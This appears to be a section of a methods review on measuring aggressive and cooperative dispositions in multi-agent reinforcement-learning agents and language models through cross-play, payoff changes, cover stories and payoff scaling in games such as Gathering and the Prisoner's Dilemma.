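Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether agents cooperate as well with partners trained by a different version of a program as with partners trained by the same version from a different seed. They made 22 versions of a program that trains agents by other-play to play a cooperative game called Yokai, changing details such as the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and the discount factor. They trained eight agents with each version and kept the 11 versions whose agents did well enough in self-play. Agents scored about the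 same with partners from a different version (an average of 4.85 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.75 to 4.94) as with partners from the same version but a different seed (4.89, with an interval of 4.61 to 5.17).

This is encouraging for coordination research but may not carry over to conflict. Other-play is meant to stop agents from developing arbitrary conventions, so it may also make them less sensitive to differences between training programs. In Gathering, changes to the discount factor and network size altered how often agents fired. Researchers who varied only the seed in a study of aggression could miss such differences and mistake a feature of one training program for a general effect of scarcity.

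The criterion for discarding weak agents also needs to change. Wolski and colleagues dropped versions with low self-play scores so that incompetence would not be mistaken for a failure to coordinate. In a game with attacks, a population may score badly because its members keep removing one another, and a researcher studying conflict would want to keep that population. Testing how well each agent collects apples alone would be a better filter.

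One version that survived the filter included three agents noticeably weaker than the rest. If every agent plays every other, a few weak agents affect a large share of the matches and can distort the average. Wolski and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals using each seed in only one pairing per version. The same precaution would prevent one unusually violent training run from making a whole training condition look violent.

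### Gathering: matches between peaceful and aggressive policies

Leibo and colleagues used cross-play in 2017, before it had that name, to find out what kind of social dilemma the game Gathering is. They took peaceful policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from worlds with scarce apples and long removals. They drew pairs of policies from these sets and had each pair play one episode, repeating this until the averages settled. Matches between two peaceful policies gave an estimate of *R*, matches between two aggressive ones gave *P*, and mixed matches gave *T* and *S*. They did this for each combination of apple supply and removal time.

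Most of the social dilemmas these combinations produced were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear are reasons to attack. Leibo and colleagues explain the fear by noting that two aggressors tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressor gets none. In Wolfpack, the same method produced all three classic games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

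The explanation of fear claims that the peaceful player does not try to shoot its attacker. A cross-play matrix should include this kind of behaviour, but the published results give only rewards. A low *S* could come from a player that holds its fire or from one that shoots back and misses. The missing figure is how often the peaceful player shoots at its attacker. In the invented matrix, this corresponds to the 30% attack rate of abundance-trained agents against scarcity-trained ones. If that 30% were instead close to the 10% rate among abundance-trained agents, their peacefulness would hardly depend on the partner.

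### HarvestPatch: a visitor among five residents

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They used HarvestPatch, a six-player version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. A patch regrows slowly when few apples are left and never recovers once it is empty. Everyone therefore does better if players leave some apples behind, but any one player gains by taking the last apple. Players have a beam, as in Gathering, but a single hit removes a player for 50 steps.

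The researchers trained populations on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 different maps, with ten training runs for each number of maps. Each population was a single policy that learned by playing with copies of itself. In cross-play, they placed one agent from one population with five from another and recorded the single agent's reward.

The visitor earned the most when it had trained on one map and the five residents had trained on 10,000. It earned the least when it had trained on 10,000 maps and the residents on one. This held both on a map that all the populations had trained on and on maps that none of them had seen. So agents trained on many maps earned less themselves, but the agents they played with earned more.

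Results from single-population groups make this look like a social dilemma. On unfamiliar maps, agents trained on 10,000 maps averaged 112.5 points each when they played together, and agents trained on one map averaged 96.9. If we treat wide training as restraint and narrow training as aggression, the four payoffs follow the Prisoner's Dilemma order, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

The published results do not show whether narrow training made the agents violent, because they include rewards but not beam use. A visitor can earn high rewards among restrained residents by shooting them or by eating the apples they leave. A version that recorded attacks would also have to account for each agent's opportunities to attack. The visitor can shoot any of five strangers, whereas each resident can shoot one stranger and four members of its own population. Dividing a resident's shots at the visitor by all its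 chances to hit anyone would make it look more tolerant of strangers than it is.

### Agents with a built-in social preference

Before trusting cross-play to find unknown dispositions, it makes sense to check that it can find one that the experimenter put there. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built suitable agents. They used *social value orientation*, a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. The researchers express a division of rewards as an angle:

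reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward).

An angle describes how much the others earn relative to the agent. It is 45° if they earn as much as the agent and about 27° if they earn half as much. Each agent has a target angle, from 0° for a selfish agent to 90° for an altruistic one. During training, it loses reward in proportion to the gap between its target and the actual angle.

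The researchers trained a population of 30 agents in an earlier version of HarvestPatch, with target angles that averaged 75° and varied between agents. They then ran 100 episodes, each with five agents drawn at random. Since each agent met many different groups, its average behaviour is a reasonable estimate of its actor effect. The agents' behaviour reflected their built-in preferences, as those with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch, kept further away from other agents and took a smaller share of the rewards. Overall, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

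This is only a partial check. The agents all came from one mixed population that had trained together, so none was tested with unfamiliar agents. The researchers chose that population from among those that had performed well. They also did not publish beam use by target angle, although a hit in this version took 50 points from the victim and 1 from the shooter. The experiment therefore shows that averaging over many companions can reveal a built-in tendency towards restraint in harvesting, but it does not test whether averaging would reveal a tendency to attack. A fuller check would involve training separate populations with targets of, say, 0° and 90°, pairing them in every combination and counting shots.

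An actor effect also describes behaviour, which can differ from the preference behind it. In populations where every agent had a target of 90°, a few agents ended up with most of the apples. Most agents could satisfy their preference by leaving apples for others, but only if some agents ate them. These populations scored 0.29 on a scale where 1 means equal rewards and 0 means that one agent gets everything, compared with 0.97 for populations with a target of 45°. An experimenter who picked one of the agents with the most apples for cross-play could easily conclude that it was selfish, even though it had the same built-in preference as all the others.

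The 2022 study shows why detecting a disposition shared by a whole population requires a comparison with another population. It measured *expected action variation*, the probability that two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same state. This was 0.30 both for agents with no built-in preference and for agents that all had a target of 45°, and 0.37 when agents' targets differed. The shared preference did not change the measure because each agent was compared only with others that had the same preference.

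### Language models that cooperate until they meet a defector

Researchers can apply the same design to language models by treating each model as a population. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion), all open models from 2024. The models played four two-player games for 50 rounds each. They answered immediately, after reasoning step by step, or after reasoning in a private scratchpad. The twelve ordered pairings of different models, four games and three ways of answering gave 144 combinations, each run ten times.

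The study measures the distance between the players' average choices and the nearest Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If the two players cooperate in fractions *a* and *b* of the rounds, the distance is √(2*a*² + 2*b*²). It is 0 when both always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. These are the average distances when each model played a copy of itself:

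| Way of answering | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Step by step | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Private scratchpad | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

When the models answered immediately, the three large ones always cooperated with their copies and with one another. But in every pairing of a large model with the 8B model, the average distance was between 0.07 and 0.09, which is close to mutual defection. A distance of 0.09 means that neither player cooperated in more than about three of 50 rounds, so the large models stopped cooperating almost at once.

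The 8B model almost certainly defected first. The large models opened with cooperation in all their self-play runs, and the prompt does not appear to identify the partner, so they had no reason to open differently against the 8B model. Their later defections look like retaliation or self-protection. Self-play would not have revealed this, because a model that always cooperates and one that cooperates until its partner defects would both keep cooperating with a copy of themselves.

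These results also show a limit of the social relations model. If we round the defection rates, a large model defects 0% of the time against a large model and 100% against the 8B model, while the 8B model always defects. The mean is then 75%, and the actor, partner and pair effects are all 25 points in size. The pair effects are large because the 8B model is already at 100% and cannot defect more when its partner changes, not because of any special relationship between the models. In such a case, it is clearer to say that the 8B model defects against everyone and the large models defect against a defector.

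Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the effect of the 8B model "contagious" and describe it as a danger to mixed populations. However, each match had only two players, and they did not test whether a large model that had been exploited would then defect against a third, cooperative player, which is what contagion in a population would require. Both the steady cooperation between large models and its collapse with the 8B model were weaker when the models reasoned step by step.

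The other games show why each pair should be tested in both seats. In one coordination game, the players want to choose the same event but prefer different ones. Of the 12 pairings that answered immediately, 11 settled mostly or entirely on the first player's preferred event, whichever model had that seat. That event was also listed first, so the order of the options may be the cause. An experimenter who always put the same model in the first seat could mistake this advantage for an assertive disposition.

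### Looking inside the models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the models' choices with a *logit lens*, which converts a model's unfinished computation at each layer into the answer it would give if it stopped there. In the 8B model, the first three-quarters of the layers favoured defection. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 in the second-last layer and fell to 0.39 in the final layer. The probability peaked at 0.97 in both the 70B model and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, ending at 0.82 and 0.59 respectively. Even the 8B model, which defected, therefore shifted towards cooperation in its late layers.

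The researchers then identified a direction in the 8B model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers, and set its strength in one layer to 20 different values. Across these values, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0.00 to 0.93. The prompts stayed the same, so the situation could not explain the change.

The intervention shows that a change inside a single model is enough to change its choice, whereas a cross-play matrix shows only that one model defects more than another. But the researchers intervened only in the 8B model, so the experiment does not establish why the large models cooperate. The direction is also uncertain. When they repeated the extraction with new prompts, they consistently found a different direction, and setting its strength in the same way had almost no effect.

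Their own data conflict with their further claim that the final drop in cooperation predicts how models behave when reasoning step by step. They describe the 70B model's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but on their scale 0.00 means mutual defection. The model with the highest final probability of cooperation thus defected most consistently.

The most useful finding for the study of dispositions is that the models' cooperation depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square" in a neutrally worded version of the game, the large models' cooperation rates fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, and the late push towards cooperation disappeared in the 8B model. The 8B model cooperated in 2% of rounds when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 51% on average when the prompt presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task but kept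 the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The models' actor effects therefore describe dispositions over a narrow range of situations. Running the cross-play again without the game's name would show whether the 8B model still sets off mutual defection.

### Which part of the training mattered

Cross-play can show that two populations behave differently towards the same partners, but not which part of their training caused the difference. In Gathering, the aggressive policies trained in worlds where apples were scarcer and players who were shot were removed for longer than in the peaceful policies' worlds. They also trained against rivals that were learning to shoot. Any of these differences could have made them more aggressive, and extra practice at aiming could have made their aggression more effective.

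Varying the number of training maps in HarvestPatch creates a similar problem. The maps differed widely in how many apples they held, so a population trained on a single map might have had many apples or very few. Populations trained on thousands of maps all had a similar mix. The effect of training on a single map could therefore be partly due to how many apples that map held.

To separate such causes, an experimenter has to vary them independently during training and use cross-play only to measure the results. For example, one could train four populations, with apples either scarce or plentiful and partners either scripted never to shoot or also learning. If only the scarcity-trained agents with learning partners had a high actor effect, scarcity alone would not explain their aggression. If both scarcity-trained populations had a high actor effect, being shot at during training would not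 be necessary to produce it.

This is much harder with large language models, because the models that researchers can compare usually differ in size, training data and later tuning at once. Comparing versions of a single model from different stages of its training partly solves the problem. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made this comparison and report that the push towards cooperation existed before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, and that tuning changed its strength. This suggests that the push came from the earlier training on large amounts of text, though it doesn't show which part of that training was responsible. A developer that keeps copies of a model from throughout its training could enter all of them in the same cross-play matrix and see when the model's treatment of other agents changed.

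## Changing what aggression pays

Cross-play changes an agent's partner but not the payoffs. An experimenter can also keep the agent, its partner and the story fixed, and change only how many points an attack gains or loses. If the agent stops attacking once attacks lose it points, the earlier payoffs were probably a large part of the cause. If it keeps attacking, something else must explain the remaining attacks.

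### Removing greed and fear separately

Four games are enough to test both reasons for attacking, greed (*T* − *R*) and fear (*P* − *S*):

| Reasons to attack | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Gain from attacking a restrained partner | Gain from attacking an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greed and fear (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Fear only (Stag Hunt) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
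| Greed only (Chicken) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Neither (Prisoner's Delight, or Harmony) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Lowering *T* from 4 to 2 removes greed, and swapping *P* and *S* removes fear. Each change moves the corresponding gain from aggression from +1 to −1, so a larger change in payoff cannot explain a stronger response to one motive.

In the last game, if the partner shows restraint, restraint earns 3 points and attacking earns 2. If the partner attacks, restraint earns 1 and attacking earns 0. Attacking therefore earns one point less than restraint whatever the partner does. Game theorists call such a choice dominated, and no belief about the partner can justify it for an agent that only wants points.

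In the two middle games, the better choice depends on how likely the partner is to show restraint. Any likelihood that makes attacking the better choice in one game makes it the worse choice in the other, so an agent that wants points and has a fixed view of its partner should never prefer to attack in both. However, its view may change if the payoffs change for both players, because the agent can then reasonably expect its partner to behave differently. An experimenter can avoid this by changing only the focal agent's payoffs, or by telling the agent that its partner chooses at random with a stated probability.

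### Attacks that lose points

An agent might attack in the game with neither motive for several reasons:

- It has a fixed habit of attacking, whatever the payoffs.
- It has misread the payoffs.
- It has recognised a famous game and is repeating a memorised answer.
- It wants to beat its rival more than it wants points.

Rivalry is a possible explanation because an attacker in this game still outscores a restrained partner 2 points to 1. Suppose an agent values its own score plus *w* times its lead over the partner. Attacking lowers its score by one point and raises its lead by one point, whether or not the partner attacks. The agent will therefore attack if *w* is greater than 1.

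Setting *T* = 1 and *S* = 2 removes this reason, because the attacker now finishes behind, with 1 point to its partner's 2. An agent that still attacks gains neither points nor a lead, though it may want to hurt its partner, who loses a point from each attack. The attacker also now loses two points instead of one, which could reduce attacks by itself. A fair comparison is a game with *T* = 3, *R* = 5, *P* = 0 and *S* = 2, where the attacker also loses two points but finishes ahead by 3 to 2. If an agent attacks in that game and stops when *T* = 1 and *R* = 3, rivalry is a good explanation.

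### Paying to stay ahead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested for rivalry by asking eight language models to choose how to divide points between themselves and another model. Each model made an initial choice, then learned that it was ahead or behind by a small or large margin, and finally saw a choice that the experimenters had assigned to the other model. It could change its answer after each piece of news. These were the options in one of the three versions:

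| Option | Points for the model | Points for the peer | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | +2 |

A model that maximizes only its own points should choose A. Option B gives up one point to turn a two-point deficit into a two-point lead, which is worthwhile if the model values a point of lead at more than a quarter of a point of its own. Options C and D give the same lead as B with fewer points, so neither self-interest nor a preference for being ahead can explain choosing them. Choosing either is equivalent to attacking when *T* = 1 and *S* = 2.

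Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every turn. In a published explanation, Claude described B as a "positive-sum outcome", although A would have given both models more. Llama 4 Maverick went further, giving up its own points and lowering the peer's score. A Qwen model started with A and switched to C after seeing its opponent choose aggressively. It gave up four points by switching to C, but could have gained the same lead with B by giving up only one. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite, but retaliation would also fit, since the model switched only after the provocation.

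Some of the apparent envy may come from arithmetic errors. DeepSeek's justification for an option that took 3 points from itself and 4 from its peer was that this left the peer one point ahead, but on those numbers DeepSeek was one point ahead. The study's "self-first" score rises as a model gives up more of its own points, so a high value indicates the opposite of self-interest.

### Game structure and cover story

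Changing the payoffs within a single story shows only how the agent responds to payoffs in that story. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) varied both the payoffs and the story. They used four games with the same structure as the greed-and-fear design and told each one as five stories, including a meeting between chief executives and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played every combination of game and story 300 times. These models are now old, but the design is still a good template.

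Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read the cooperation rates for two of the stories off the published charts. Converted into defection rates, their approximate figures are:

| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | Llama 2, business | Llama 2, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (greed and fear) | 91% | 68% | 100% | 1% | 97% | 9% |
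| Chicken (greed only) | 87% | 66% | 100% | 1% | 86% | 7% |
| Stag Hunt (fear only) | 83% | 66% | 18% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Delight (neither) | 81% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

In the business story, removing greed cut GPT-4's defection rate by 82 percentage points when fear was present and by 100 when it was absent. In the story about friends, GPT-4 almost never defected in any game, so changing the payoffs made almost no difference. The story and the payoffs clearly interacted, and testing only the story about friends would have suggested that payoffs don't affect GPT-4's choices.

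GPT-3.5 defected in 81% of business meetings where defection could only lose it points. Lorè and Heydari suggest that it may have had spiteful preferences. Rivalry could explain the defections, since a lone defector in their version still outscored its partner by 5 points to 3. But when they asked GPT-3.5 to explain a choice in this game, it wrote that 2 points was higher than 3. That error makes it hard to conclude anything about the model's attitude to its partner, though the explanation is only weak evidence about the other runs, in which the model gave its choice without reasoning.

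Lorè and Heydari also conclude that GPT-4 could not fully tell the games apart, because it treated Chicken much like the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt much like Prisoner's Delight. But the payoffs could explain this pattern too. All four games used the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 2, which made greed worth plus or minus 5 points and fear only plus or minus 1. A player that put the chance of its partner cooperating above one-sixth would maximise its points by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken and cooperating in the other two games. GPT-4's choices in the business story are therefore close to a competent player's. Making greed and fear equally large, as in the four games at the start of this section, would reduce this ambiguity.

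The effect of the friendly story is also ambiguous. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues treat the stories as different descriptions of the same game because the points are identical. But GPT-4 justified cooperating with a friend partly by saying that its ultimate goal was to benefit the friendship, so the story may have given the model something to value besides points. A condition in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) could help resolve this. The study varies agents' identities in a four-player game with fixed payoffs, and in this condition it instructs every agent to maximise its numerical payoff. If a story still changes a model's choices after that instruction, a change of goal becomes a less likely explanation.

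*GT-HarmBench* (2026) examined the same question with newer models by adding explicit numerical payoffs to realistic descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Across 14 models, choices that fitted a Nash equilibrium became 7.7 percentage points more common, and choices best for the players jointly became 10.6 points less common. When models saw 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs and no story, they defected about 91% of the time on average.

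The numbers may have made the incentives clearer, or they may have made a realistic problem look like a textbook exercise in which defection is the expected answer. Adding payoffs that favour restraint would help distinguish these explanations. If models became more selfish even with those payoffs, the resemblance to an exercise would be the more likely cause.

### Famous games and memorised answers

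The Prisoner's Dilemma is so widely discussed that a model can answer it without using the payoffs it is given. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo by swapping the consequences of "cooperate" and "defect". In the standard version, two cooperators each serve one year in prison, two defectors each serve three, and a lone defector goes free while the other prisoner serves five. In the flipped version, "cooperate" is the selfish choice.

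Each model made the opening move of a repeated game 20 times per condition. Ong first named the game in the prompt, then removed its name but kept the prisoners and the two words, and finally replaced them with options X and Y and losses in dollars. The table shows how often the models chose "defect", or its replacement Y:

| Wording | Model | Standard, with reasoning | Flipped, with reasoning | Standard, no reasoning | Flipped, no reasoning |
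|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Game named | Mistral Nemo | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name removed | GPT-4o | 0% | 35% | 0% | 70% |
| Name removed | Mistral Nemo | 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral wording | GPT-4o | 5% | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Neutral wording | Mistral Nemo | 11% | 75% | 0% | 90% |

When the game was named, both models chose "cooperate" every time, even in the flipped version, where it was the selfish option. Their choices would look consistently cooperative if scored by label, but restrained in the standard game and aggressive in the flipped one if scored by consequences. Neither score would be a good guide to how the models treat a rival, because both models were following well-known advice to start by cooperating. With neutral wording, they mostly chose the restrained option in both versions.

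Reasoning did not reliably prevent the mistake. After Ong removed the game's name, GPT-4o chose the restrained option in the flipped game less often with reasoning (35%) than without (70%), and it sometimes filled in the familiar payoffs from memory while reasoning. With 20 runs each, however, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that difference. The neutral version also replaced prison with money and called the game a competition, so it is unclear which of the removed words mattered most.

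Researchers now often disguise the games they give models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* leaves out the game's name and the prison story, and has models choose between blue and yellow. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) generates new payoffs for each training example, so a model cannot have memorised the answer.

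Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournaments were reasoning. As evidence, they say that matches against other models create situations that training data cannot have covered, and that the models had different strategic styles. The first argument is better, because different styles could also arise if the models had absorbed different advice about the same famous game.

### Multiplying every payoff

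Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, λ, changes the size of the stakes but not which choice is best. With *p* again as the chance that the partner shows restraint, the expected gain from attacking becomes

λ × [*p*(*T* − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*)].

If the part in brackets is positive, it stays positive when all payoffs are scaled by the same factor. Scaling doesn't change the choice of an agent that values its lead either, because the lead grows by that factor too. Greed, fear and rivalry therefore can't explain a change in behaviour when payoffs go from single points to thousands.

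A model may attack more often as the payoffs grow because it also weighs something that does not grow with them. Suppose it treats attacking as a wrong as bad as losing 5 points. It will refuse to attack for a gain of 1 point but will attack for a gain of 10. Noise could also explain the increase, if the model chooses more consistently when the difference between its options is larger. Under a common formula for noisy choice, the probability of attacking is 1/(1 + e^(−gain)). The model then attacks 52% of the time for a gain of 0.1, 73% for a gain of 1, and almost always for a gain of 10.

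*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of scaling payoffs in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. It used FAIRGAME, a software framework that runs games between language models from a description of the payoffs, prompts and players. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played in English and Vietnamese, with prompts that gave each player a cooperative or selfish personality. The payoffs were penalties, which players had to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and its partner received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10.

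They report that the smallest penalties led to more defection across models, languages and personalities. But in the round-by-round choices, GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no clear pattern. Language could also outweigh personality. Pairs of GPT-4o or Mistral players with cooperative personalities strongly favoured defection in Vietnamese, and models that did well in English often did badly in Vietnamese, or vice versa.

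In the same study, three players repeatedly chose whether to put 10 points into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied and split equally. Raising the multiplier reduced a player's loss from contributing, from 6.33 points at a multiplier of 1.1 to 3.33 at 2.0 and 0.33 at 2.9. Models contributed more at higher multipliers. Keeping the points was always better for the individual, so the increase suggests that the models gave some weight to the group's gain or were less careful when a mistake lost them few points.

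With a selfish personality, the models contributed at most about 2% of the time in either language. With a cooperative personality, their contributions depended much more on language, and GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese. A model can therefore follow one personality prompt reliably but not its opposite.

### A larger test of scaling

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with five newer models, five languages and ten payoff multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. The models made 200,000 decisions, always playing against copies of themselves. The table shows the lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten multipliers. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when its prompt called it cooperative instead of selfish.

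| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Effect of cooperative persona, multiplier 0.1 or less | Effect of cooperative persona, multiplier 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

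The highest of ten averages will exceed the lowest by chance alone, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among games to see how large a spread chance would produce. Every model's spread was larger than chance could plausibly explain. Some models moved in opposite directions, so averaging across models is misleading. The pooled spread was 15.4 points, while Grok's was 63.6.

The largest changes mostly came at small multipliers. When the multiplier is 0.1 or less, every penalty is 1 or below and most are decimals, so the models may have been responding to how the numbers look rather than to the size of the stakes. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by describing the same sum as 0.60 dollars and as 60 cents. Han and colleagues propose a version without numbers that describes each outcome only by its rank.

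Surprisingly, Qwen and Grok cooperated much more when given a selfish persona, and at the smallest scales all five models did. One explanation is that the models sometimes treated the penalties as rewards. If higher numbers were better, the option counted as cooperation would earn more whatever the partner did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players would do better if both chose the other option. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with cooperation and defection reversed, so a selfish model that made this mistake would be counted as a cooperator.

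There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Huynh and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties when playing in Vietnamese for the smallest amounts. In the larger study, the Arabic and Chinese prompts stated the outcomes as penalties but told models to maximise their reward. Han and colleagues confirmed that their records scored each choice correctly, but note that this does not show whether the models understood the game. Their other explanations for the effects of scale include differences in how companies train their models and a distorted imitation of how people respond to stakes.

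Repetition may also enlarge a small initial effect. In all five models, the next move depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's. If a change of scale makes a model defect in the opening round, it may keep defecting because it defected before. Comparing only opening moves would show how much of the effect is present from the start.

### When unchanged behaviour is evidence of a disposition

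A model that attacks equally often in all four greed-and-fear games may have a disposition to attack that does not depend on payoffs, or it may have failed to work out the payoffs. The experimenter has to rule out the second explanation before accepting the first. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues make a similar point about stories. In their comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 looks the most robust because the story changed its choices least, but its choices changed little because it defected most of the time in both conditions.

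A comprehension check can consist of a few questions with definite answers, such as how many points the model gets if it attacks and its partner does not, which choice earns it more if its partner attacks, who finishes ahead, and whether a higher number is better. The experimenter should ask them in a separate copy of the conversation, so that answering does not influence the choice, and should decide beforehand how many correct answers count as a pass. A version with no partner, in which the model chooses between 2 points and 3, also helps.

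The check must use the same wording as the game. Ong found that GPT-4o could follow flipped payoffs when the options were X and Y but ignored them when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma. Passing a check on the neutral version would have been little evidence about the named one. Even with the same wording, a correct answer shows only that a model can work out the payoffs when asked, and it may not do so when choosing.

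If a model passes a comprehension check, faces an unfamiliar game with neutral labels, and still attacks when *T* = 1 and *S* = 2, then misreading, memory and rivalry are unlikely explanations, and the best remaining one is a habit of attacking or a wish to harm the partner. This conclusion applies only to the stories and wordings tested. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found significant differences in cooperation between several descriptions of the same Prisoner's Dilemma, so results from a single description are limited evidence of a disposition.

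### Agents that learn payoffs from reward

A player trained by reinforcement learning, such as those in Gathering, has no payoff table to read, and reward affects it only by changing its weights during training. If the experimenter freezes the weights and then deducts a point for every hit, the player will keep firing as before, however strongly reward shaped its behaviour. Researchers cannot ask it comprehension questions, so they need to test it both before and after retraining.

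The test before retraining measures how the policy transfers to the new payoffs. It is most useful when the player can see the effects of the change, such as a rival returning sooner after a hit. A policy that fires less in response has learned to take such signs into account, while one that fires just as often has kept a habit that no longer benefits it.

The experimenter then lets the player learn under the new payoffs and measures its attack rate again. Two comparison groups are necessary. One continues training for the same number of steps under the old payoffs, which shows how much behaviour would have changed without the new payoffs. The other trains from scratch under the new payoffs.

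| Retrained players | Players trained from scratch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop attacking | Do not attack | The old payoffs sustained the attacks |
| Keep attacking | Do not attack | The earlier training left a habit that further learning has not removed |
| Keep attacking | Attack | The new payoffs still reward attacks, perhaps indirectly |

A player that keeps attacking after retraining may do so only because of how the retraining was set up. If it rarely tries anything new, it may never discover that restraint now earns more, and a longer run or more random actions could end the attacks. Recording the attack rate throughout retraining would show whether it is still falling when the experiment stops.

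## Giving the same conflict to different models

This design reverses the payoff experiments by keeping the conflict fixed and changing the agent. An experimenter gives the same scenario, word for word, to several language models and compares how often each one attacks. This is the consensus comparison in Kelley's scheme. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an early version by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios.

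### What changes along with the model

As in cross-play between language models, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini changes the network's size, training text and fine-tuning at once. The models may also differ in how much they reason before answering and in default settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) lists training data, architecture, system instructions, prompting and output constraints as influences on an agent's behaviour. Using the same prompt for every model equalises only some of these.

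This matters little if the aim is to choose between finished products. But a difference between two models can't show that, for instance, safety training made one of them peaceful. Isolating a cause requires a narrower comparison, such as testing one model before and after fine-tuning, or with more and less reasoning.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people would be. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so five models may all attack because they learned the same stories about rivals. An agent with a different background might not attack in the same conflict.

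Exact model versions also matter. Payne gives the full version name of each model. Chupilkin names two of the four models only as Sonnet and Gemini, which could mean any of several releases, and does not report temperatures or reasoning settings. Another researcher repeating Chupilkin's experiment could not be sure of testing the same agents.

### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin gave GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini a simple conflict. In each period, two agents choose at the same time between "attack" and "do nothing". The game ends when either agent attacks or after ten periods, but the agents read only that the number of periods is unknown. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking a peaceful partner, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma order, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

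Three variations each changed one thing. In one there was a third agent, in another the agents were told that there were exactly ten periods, and in the last they could send public messages. Each model played 20 games in each condition, 320 in total. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war, which Chupilkin defines as at least one agent attacking. The figures for each model in each condition follow from the totals and changes that Chupilkin reports.

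| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 | 75.0 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 32.5 |
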